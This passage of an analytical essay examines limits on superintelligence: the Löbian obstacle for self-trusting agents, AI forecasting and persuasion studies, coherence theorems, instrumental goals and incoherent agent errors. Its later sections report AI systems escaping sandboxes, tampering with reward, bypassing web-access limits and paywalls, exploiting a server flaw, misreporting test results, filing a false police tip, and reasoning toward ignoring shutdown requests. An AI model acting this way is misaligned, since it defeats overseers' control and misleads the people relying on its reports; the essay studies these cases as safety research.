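To see why, let S be "the bridge is safe", and suppose that the axioms prove "if S has a proof, then S is true". Gödel's methods let us write a statement L that amounts to "if L has a proof, then the bridge is safe". Now imagine that L has a proof. The axioms then prove that if L has a proof, the bridge is safe. They also prove that L has a proof, because a machine can check a proof step by step. The axioms therefore prove that the bridge is safe, so, by our supposition, it is safe.

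We have shown that if L has a proof, then the bridge is safe. This statement is L itself, so we have proved L. Since L has a proof, it follows that the bridge is safe, even though nobody has inspected it. If a set of axioms implied that every statement provable from them is true, we could use them to prove any statement in this way, including 0 = 1.

### Trusting a successor

This is a problem for a machine that acts only when it can prove the action is safe, and that is considering building a better version of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff modelled such machines in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced their paper, explains that the agents are called "tiling" because each one approves a successor much like itself, with similar goals, and the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), there is no deep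 difference between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same over time.

The machine can't check its successor's actions one by one, because a more capable successor will probably find actions the first machine could not foresee. So it has to argue in general that everything the successor does will be safe, since the successor will act only when it has a proof that the action is safe. This argument relies on the step from "there is a proof that the action is safe" to "the action is safe". If the successor uses the same axioms, the first machine can prove that step only for actions it can already prove safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

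A machine could approve a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger set of axioms can prove that a weaker one is sound. But each generation could then prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, though they said that these only partly solved the underlying puzzles. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the second machine look for proofs while the first takes all the actions. The first machine can then check each proof itself and doesn't need to trust the second machine in general, but the second machine only assists the first and doesn't replace it.

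Game theorists and philosophers often model rational agents with standard logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that these logics become inconsistent once agents can form self-referring statements about what they know or believe, and proposes two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that successful AI systems have come to rely on statistics instead of logic. He argues that a machine's proof that an action is safe depends on assumptions about its observations and memory, so the proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. That seems right for actions in the world, but a machine that works with probabilities still needs some reason to rely on its successor's probabilities.

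### Trust without proof

Logical inductors provide part of that reason. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) shows that a reasoner should not always follow this plausible rule: if it learns that it will later be more than 90 per cent confident of something, it should be at least 90 per cent confident now. Take the statement "I will later be less than 90 per cent confident of this statement". If the reasoner learns that its later confidence will be above 90 per cent, it should conclude that the statement is false.

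A logical inductor satisfies a slightly weaker rule, in which it learns its later confidence only approximately. It can't tell exactly which side of 90 per cent that confidence will be on, so the paradoxical statement no longer gives it a reason to distrust its later self, and it comes to trust its future beliefs. It also comes to expect that its axioms won't produce a contradiction within any length of time it can specify, although it can't prove that they never will.

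This trust concerns the beliefs of the same reasoner with more time to think. It doesn't extend to goals or to new designs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) discuss trust in goals in *Understanding Trust*. They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Their simplest agent uses expected utility to choose a complete policy, which specifies what to do in every situation it might meet. They assume that the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how it works inside. The agent could then achieve anything a rewritten version could by acting as that version would, without changing its own program, so it never prefers to rewrite itself.

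Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying, because no realistic agent could settle its whole policy in one calculation. An agent that decides one situation at a time can get stuck with a worse policy. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and someone wipes its memory of the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for one of each. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, although it would gain by rewriting itself to press green both times. Demski and colleagues first extend their result to agents that decide one situation at a time by assuming that they never get stuck in this way.

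The assumption about outcomes can also fail. Suppose a machine's goal is to plant trees, and a donor who can inspect its program offers to plant a million if the machine adopts a different goal. The machine could not fool the donor by pretending to change, so it might get more trees planted by giving up its goal than by keeping it.

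## Flawless prediction of people and events: what survives

A reasoner that makes the best use of its computing will still be wrong about many future events. How much this matters depends on what people expect of a superintelligence. They may expect it to get every forecast right, to forecast far better than humans do, or to forecast just well enough to gain an advantage over humans.

People who hear a prediction and defy it, imprecise measurements, chaos and limited computing all rule out perfect foresight. But these limits apply to people as well as machines, so most of them don't determine how much better than people a machine could predict. Chaos might keep a machine from doing much better, but only where human forecasters have nearly reached the prediction horizon already. Even a small advantage can be useful. A bookmaker whose odds are slightly better than everyone else's can make money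 without knowing who will win any particular race. But a better forecaster gains nothing against an opponent who chooses at random in the right proportions, as Holmes could against Moriarty.

### The case for a low ceiling

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that a machine could forecast human affairs much better than people can. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that chess is a misleading example of superhuman ability, because machines win at it only because people calculate slowly, and speed matters little in most areas. They add that in some areas chance causes so much unavoidable error that human performance is "essentially near that limit".

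Their two examples are forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will "not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They predict the same for "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". They concede that these predictions aren't yet precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

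A small example shows what such a limit would look like. Suppose that, on all the evidence anyone could gather, a candidate has a 70 per cent chance of winning. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a forecaster who says 70 per cent has an average squared error of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21

A forecaster who says 60 per cent has an average error of 0.22. The best possible forecaster does only slightly better, because nearly all the error comes from chance.

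Even so, the better forecaster could profit from the difference. If the other forecaster sells bets for 60p that pay £1 when the candidate wins, the better one gains 10p per bet on average by buying them. After 100 such bets on unrelated elections, the buyer can expect to be £10 ahead and has only about a 1 per cent chance of having lost money. A small advantage in accuracy can therefore be valuable even when a low ceiling prevents any forecaster from doing far better than people.

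The ceiling on accuracy also depends on the forecaster's data. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the unavoidable error to randomness in the events, but Laplace would have called much of it ignorance. Many voters make up their minds weeks before an election, and a company that could read their private messages might reasonably be 95 per cent sure of the result when a pollster is 70 per cent sure. The argument for a low ceiling is strongest where everyone has the same information.

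In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that there are "diminishing returns to information-processing skills with longer horizons". A sophisticated model may easily beat a rule of thumb at predicting next week, but the two do equally badly at predicting the distant future. Barak and Edelman accept that AI may far surpass people in many fields. But if a company run entirely by AI competed with one that had a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, they expect the AI chief executive would have only a small advantage, if any.

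Barak and Edelman take some of their evidence from the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Those who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while those who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored only about 0.85 above, though they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 per cent of scorers.

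But in the same data, heads of companies with 10 to 24 employees had scored only about 0.4 above average, so scores rose with company size. No group averaged more than 1.2 above, so we can't infer from these figures how useful a much larger advantage would be. A leader who can keep changing course also needs only short-range forecasts, as does the controller of a chaotic system.

Barak and Edelman say only that their claims are more likely to be true than false, so they don't have to show that every long-range plan an AI might make would fail. One reader argued that they do, because an AI would need only one such plan to work.

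### Bots against professional forecasters

Forecasting tournaments now test prediction directly. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and had never been won by an AI. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) warns that results like these come from something closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. He has no obvious motive to play the results down, since he works with a company whose AI came third in the spring Cup.

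Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a stricter test in which Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bot team's average score per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
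| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The scale is logarithmic. For a yes-or-no question, a gap of 20 points is roughly the difference between giving the actual outcome a probability of 61 per cent and giving it 50 per cent. A gap of 0.26 points is the difference between 50.1 and 50 per cent.

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93.5 per cent of the time. The implied margin of error is about six points either way, so either team could be several points better. Individually, the professionals did better than the team result suggests. Four of the ten beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more bots didn't help.

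The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reached a similar conclusion from a different set of questions. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that an AI that relies on market prices will move whenever the market does. In one of its examples, superforecasters barely changed their forecasts while the US Federal Reserve gave no signal, and they were right. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, but its objection is reasonable, because a program that copies a good price will look like a good forecaster even if it adds no information of its own.

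### Has AI reached the ceiling?

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far. But a tie between bots and people is weak evidence of a limit on forecasting accuracy, because bots that later surpass people would also tie with them at some point. Bots might also stall near the human level because they learn from human forecasts and market prices, even if better forecasts are possible.

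If people are already near the limit, the bots' score should stay close to zero as the underlying models improve; otherwise, the bots should eventually take a clear lead. One more season may not settle the question, because Metaculus would need at least four times as many questions as it used in the summer to tell a true three-point lead from a tie. The autumn Cup, which Metaculus (2026) is running until 1 January 2027, will produce another ranking, but a second AI victory there would be weaker evidence than a lead over the same professionals.

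De Neufville says that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and support their analysis. If the bots improve and the professionals use the bots' work, both teams will become more accurate and the gap between them will stay at zero. Besides measuring the gap, researchers would therefore have to check whether forecasts on questions of similar difficulty were becoming more accurate over the years. They would also have to decide whether a leading AI model counts as one of the "simple automated tools" that Narayanan and Kapoor allow the human team.

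De Neufville gives reasons to think the bots can still improve. They can't read some web pages that people can, they are sometimes overconfident, and they make mistakes with probability. In half an hour, they can also do research that would take him a week. For one question, his company's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. Correcting known mistakes should improve the forecasts at least a little, though nobody knows by how much.

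These contests don't test Barak and Edelman's claim, because the questions resolve within months. Barak and Edelman would expect any lead the bots gain to shrink on questions about events five or ten years away, and testing that will take five or ten years.

Even a definite ceiling on forecasting wouldn't prevent a machine from being superintelligent, because it could still far surpass people at nearly everything else.

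Markets test for an advantage more directly, since traders profit only if they know something that the price doesn't yet reflect. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes meeting one founder whose AI had reportedly turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and another who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25 per cent. Alexander believes them, but such successes are hard to interpret without knowing how many people tried. If 65,536 people each started with $35 and made sixteen fair double-or-nothing bets, on average one would finish with about $2.3 million. A real advantage would also be hard to keep at that scale, because large bets move the price.

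### Persuading people

Someone who can influence events has less need to predict them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table gives the effects in points, compared with a chat about something else.

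| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them in advance, and could win up to £1,000. As coaching, they studied what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI's estimated effect was larger than any individual persuader's.

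In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3p, compared with 6.6p for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

This doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which concerns persuading people to act against their own interest. They had already dismissed an earlier test, in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often donate to charity willingly. But the experiments do undermine their reasons for the prediction, because human persuaders were not near the limit and speed mattered a great deal. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters.

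The slower AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the experiments, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. Participants were also poor at noticing which persuaders had made things up. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Knowing this distinction does little to help people who can't tell which of 37 claims are false.

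Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

### Getting people to listen

The participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

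Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21. Measured in standard deviations, which use the full range of attitudes, the open conversation had about ten times the effect. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. Covert arguments may not be weak in themselves, since someone who rarely mentioned the policy would rarely have seen one.

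In an experiment on conspiracy theories, *Just the Facts* (2026) found that telling participants beforehand that an AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect. The AI was much less persuasive when it couldn't use evidence or counterarguments. An AI's ability to persuade may therefore depend less on hiding its purpose than on finding people willing to listen.

This may explain why, as Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, there is no evidence of AI persuasion outside experiments, even though every political campaign could use it.

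### Influence without exact prediction

A campaign can influence a crowd without predicting what any one person in it will do. Suppose a million people will vote on a policy, and a campaign persuades a tenth of them to have one open conversation. If each conversation has the 21-point effect that Velez and colleagues found, the campaign gains about 21,000 supporters without knowing in advance who they will be. If the effect fades as it did for Hackenburg and colleagues, only about 3,000 will remain ten months later, so the timing of the conversations matters. A rival campaign with the same AI might win just as many people back.

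A covert effect of 1 point would also win 10,000 supporters if all million voters used the same chatbot. Few campaigns could arrange that, but the chatbot's maker could. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that supply persuasive AI may gain more power than those who use it, because the companies decide which positions it will argue for.

A plan that needs the help of one particular person is much riskier, because an effect that holds on average may not hold for that person. A machine could improve its chances by approaching many people. Suppose it needs a password from any one of a company's employees, and each has a 1 per cent chance of giving it away. If it can approach 100 of them independently, it has a 63 per cent chance of success. But if each approach also has a 10 per cent chance of leading someone to raise the alarm and end the attempt, its chance of success is at most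 about 9 per cent, however many employees the company has.

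## Perfect pursuit of a goal: what survives

A machine that approaches one employee after another until someone gives it a password is pursuing a goal, even though most of its attempts fail. Some arguments that superintelligence is dangerous assume only this kind of persistence. Others assume that the machine would pursue its goal perfectly. To do that, it would need a complete and consistent ranking of all possible outcomes, and it would have to take the best available action every time, keep the same goal forever, and never make a mistake that someone else could exploit.

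### A courier that trades in circles

Suppose a program manages a delivery van, and its only goal is to finish the day with as much money as possible. It holds a contract to deliver parcels to 50 addresses, and a broker offers to swap this for another contract, for a fee. A contract's value depends on the shortest route through its addresses, so the program faces a travelling-salesman problem. It has one second to reply, and it spends nearly all of that time evaluating the offered contract and makes only a rough estimate for the one it holds.

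Contracts A, B and C each earn £100 by the best route. The careful search finds that route, but the rough estimate comes to only £94. The program pays £5 to swap A for B because £100 less the £5 fee looks better than £94. For the same reason, it pays £5 to swap B for C and another £5 to swap C for A. It now has the contract it started with and £15 less.

The program's goal ranks outcomes completely and consistently, because the program can compare any two sums of money. Limited computing makes its ranking of contracts unreliable, because it has to work out what each contract is worth. It could escape this loop by recording that A is worth £100. But if the broker can make a contract from any combination of 100 jobs, there are about 10³⁰ possible contracts, far too many for the program to record the value of each.

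Taking the best action every time is unachievable for the same reason. Even the best program that the van's computer can run will sometimes choose a bad route.

Keeping the same goal is much easier. "Make as much money as possible today" fits on one line, and a computer can copy it without error. Löb's theorem may stop the program from proving that a redesigned successor will pursue the same goal, but the goal can last without that proof. Language models differ because training spreads their tendencies across billions of numbers instead of writing a goal as a line of text, and further training can change those tendencies.

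Whether the program makes exploitable mistakes depends on who is looking for them. A broker with a faster computer can probably always find a contract that the program overvalues. But the program can easily limit its losses by refusing to spend more than £20 a day on swaps.

### Money pumps and coherence theorems

Philosophers call the broker's trick a money pump. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives a similar example, in which someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will keep paying for taxis from one city to the next. Any consistent ranking of the cities would prevent this, and no consistent ranking is more logical than another. The example illustrates one of a large family of "coherence theorems". Yudkowsky argues that together they show that an agent that doesn't defeat itself acts as if it gives every outcome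 a number, called its utility, and maximizes the utility it expects on average.

The argument for danger adds two steps. The first is that a very capable machine would remove such waste from its own decisions and so come to maximize expected utility. The second is that a machine maximizing almost any utility function would reshape the world in ways that leave no room for people.

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) denies that any theorem supports the first of these steps. Such a theorem would have to show that agents who don't maximize expected utility risk following a dominated strategy, one that another available strategy beats. The best-known candidate, which von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in the 1940s, shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy all its axioms acts like a maximizer, but it doesn't cover agents that break the axioms.

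One of the axioms, completeness, requires an agent either to prefer one of any two options or to value them exactly equally. Suppose an agent prefers a £100 book token to a £90 one but has no preference between either token and a concert ticket. It can't value the ticket exactly as much as both tokens, so its ranking has a gap. It might swap the £100 token for the ticket, then the ticket for the £90 token, and lose £10. Thornley points out that the agent can prevent this by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up the £100 token, it would refuse the £90 one and avoid the loss, even though its ranking is still incomplete.

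Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he used "coherence theorem" loosely, for any result showing that an agent must be consistent in some way if it avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour. This may settle the dispute over the phrase, but it doesn't rescue the argument for danger, because the agent with the book token is consistent in some way but still isn't a maximizer.

Rohin Shah, another critic, has objected that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. A robot that twitches for ever is a perfect maximizer if the function gives its top score to twitching. An agent could therefore satisfy every axiom without having anything we would call a goal. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is still a pressure towards having goals. The courier program, for example, has a reason to repair itself once it detects the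 missing £15, and each repair makes it pursue money more single-mindedly. That seems right for an agent that already has something like a goal, but the pressure fades once finding the next mistake costs more in computing than the mistake itself, because the program then earns more by leaving it alone.

### Mistakes that people cannot find

Yudkowsky has also described a weaker standard, efficiency. An agent is efficient relative to people if they can't predict which way its estimates will be wrong and can't think of a better plan than the one it chose. It may still make mistakes often. The chess engine Komodo doesn't play perfectly, but a grandmaster who disagrees with one of its moves is probably wrong. None of the impossibility proofs rules out such an agent.

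Being far better than people on average doesn't meet this standard, though. The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but in 2023 an amateur, Kellin Pelrine, beat it in 14 of 15 games. He slowly encircled one of its groups of stones while distracting it elsewhere on the board, a tactic another program had discovered by playing more than a million games against KataGo. A superintelligence might well have weaknesses like this, but its opponents would have to find them without a million practice games.

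### Goals that help with other goals

The main argument for danger that doesn't assume a perfect maximizer concerns instrumental goals, which are useful for reaching other goals. Steve Omohundro made it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence*. A machine will probably achieve more of almost any final goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal, and gets more money, energy and computing power. For example, a machine can't deliver parcels or prove theorems while it is off. Omohundro also expected machines to turn themselves into expected-utility maximizers, but the point about resources doesn't depend on that.

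We can use the courier program to test how much optimization the argument requires. Suppose the errors in its estimates of what each option will earn follow a bell curve, with a typical error of £5 either way, and it takes the option with the higher estimate. If two routes differ by £1, it picks the better one only about 56 per cent of the time. Now suppose someone asks it to shut down for the afternoon, which would lose it £20, and it can ignore the request. It will rank ignoring the request higher 99.8 per cent of the time, because £20 is large compared with its errors.

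So a tendency is enough, but the program must also consider ignoring the request, which a route planner that compares only routes never does. Its goal must also not include anything that outweighs the £20, such as a penalty for disobeying. Thornley has since proposed building machines with deliberate gaps in their preferences, so that a machine with no preference between an early shutdown and a late one would give up nothing to delay shutdown.

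The machine also has to keep its goal long enough to benefit. If it has a 10 per cent chance each day of switching to a different goal, its current goal has only a 48 per cent chance of lasting a week. An investment that takes a week to pay off must therefore more than double in value to be worthwhile. The machine still has a reason to acquire resources, but only those that pay off soon.

### Do machines become more coherent as they improve?

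In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess" hypothesis, which holds that the more intelligent something is, the less coherent its behaviour becomes and the less well a single goal describes it. He asked some people to rank AI models, non-human beings, famous people and organizations by intelligence, and others to rank them by coherence. The more intelligent something seemed to one group, the less coherent it tended to seem to the other.

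These were impressions, and they may partly reflect how many goals something has. A chess champion with a family and a garden looks less single-minded than an ant, but may pursue each goal far more effectively.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the hypothesis to a more exact test, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the researchers. They split a model's error into two parts:

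error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. A clock that is always five minutes slow has a bias² of 25 and no variance. One that is five minutes slow half the time and five minutes fast the other half has no bias and a variance of 25. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 for the slow clock and 1 for the erratic one.

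They ran most tasks at least 30 times on models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Since harder questions take more reasoning, the researchers also compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer ones were much more incoherent, though about equally accurate.

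Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors on easy questions were more coherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the networks improved faster at learning where the lowest point was than at moving towards it steadily.

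Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it consistently pursues a wrong goal. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise while behaviour gets steadier. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, which makes its incoherence 25 per cent. A larger model with a bias² of 0.04 and a variance of 0.06 has an incoherence of 60 per cent, although both kinds of error are smaller.

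Bias doesn't necessarily come from a wrong goal either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for GPT-5 on tasks, mostly in software, that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed ones, then by a similar calculation only a sixth of its error was variance and the rest was bias. But it probably failed the same tasks every time because it couldn't do them, not because it was pursuing some other goal. High variance also doesn't necessarily mean that a consistent goal is missing. A burglar who breaks into a different house every night has the same goal throughout.

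Hägele and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limit. They believe training rewarded their models for roughly the right things on these tasks. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models improve if training rewarded the wrong thing.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that supports this worry. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises in which models could get a high score by cheating, and the model became strongly driven to score well. In simulations, it broke out of the closed system it was supposed to stay in, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward function. Anthropic's released models did not go nearly as far in the same cybersecurity simulations. Faulty training can therefore make a model pursue a wrong target fairly steadily, even if most ordinary errors are random.

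Random errors are also easier to reduce. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging six answers from the larger model in the example would cut its incoherence from 60 to 20 per cent. The researchers note that an agent usually can't average its actions in the world, because it can't undo them and try again. It could still compare several plans before acting on one.

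### Persistence in current agents

METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, defines a model's "time horizon" as the time a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that this horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks gave unreliable results for horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that the abilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly but getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

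A model with a long horizon can still fail often. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same for every hour's worth of work, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete a 48-hour task one time in eight. It would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks that take up to about 14 minutes. Real agents can repair some of their mistakes, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Agents persist most successfully when they can check their progress. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the results useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work and that none met the standard it expects of an employee.

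Sometimes an agent pursues the appearance of success instead of the goal itself. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. One agent reported converting a set of software tests, although it had deleted one that it failed to convert.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes agents that kept going when they should have stopped. Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. It also found ways to reach data that a website had put behind a fee or an access token, and exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal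 real-world impact, but it has cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

In these cases Claude treated a restriction as an obstacle to its task, much as we would expect from the argument about instrumental goals, and it didn't need a perfect plan to do so. But it was trying to finish a small job, and nothing in the report suggests that it was gathering resources for later. Anthropic found the same narrow focus when it investigated earlier incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. It reported in September that the models kept working on the exercise they had been given, except that some tried to end it.

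Another case looks more like a hot mess. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in a form saying it might have information. No restriction blocked it from doing so, and it is hard to think of a goal the false tip would have served beyond completing the example.

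Anthropic has also collected cases in which models acted on motives of their own against a user's instructions, such as protecting another model or steering a human co-worker. These cases are closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom feared, but we can't infer from them how often such behaviour occurs or how long a model would keep it up.

### Consistent and erratic agents

Erratic agents are dangerous mainly when they are run many times. Suppose an agent randomly does something harmful in one run out of 1,000. A hundred test runs have only about a 10 per cent chance of revealing the problem, and a company that then runs the agent a million times should expect about 1,000 accidents. A second agent that checks the work could prevent many of these, because the two are unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time.

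An agent that consistently pursues a wrong goal is easier to catch if a test happens to include a situation in which that goal leads to harm. But a copy of the agent would be a poor checker, because it would have the same goal. The harm can also accumulate. Unlike random accidents, which push in different directions, many small steps towards one goal can together achieve something that no single step could.

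An agent may also be erratic about which goals it adopts but persistent once it has adopted one. If one run in 50 turned into a determined effort to avoid shutdown, Hägele and colleagues' measure would count nearly all of that as variance. Each of those runs could still do as much damage as a run of a consistent agent, if it lasted long enough for the agent to carry out its plan.
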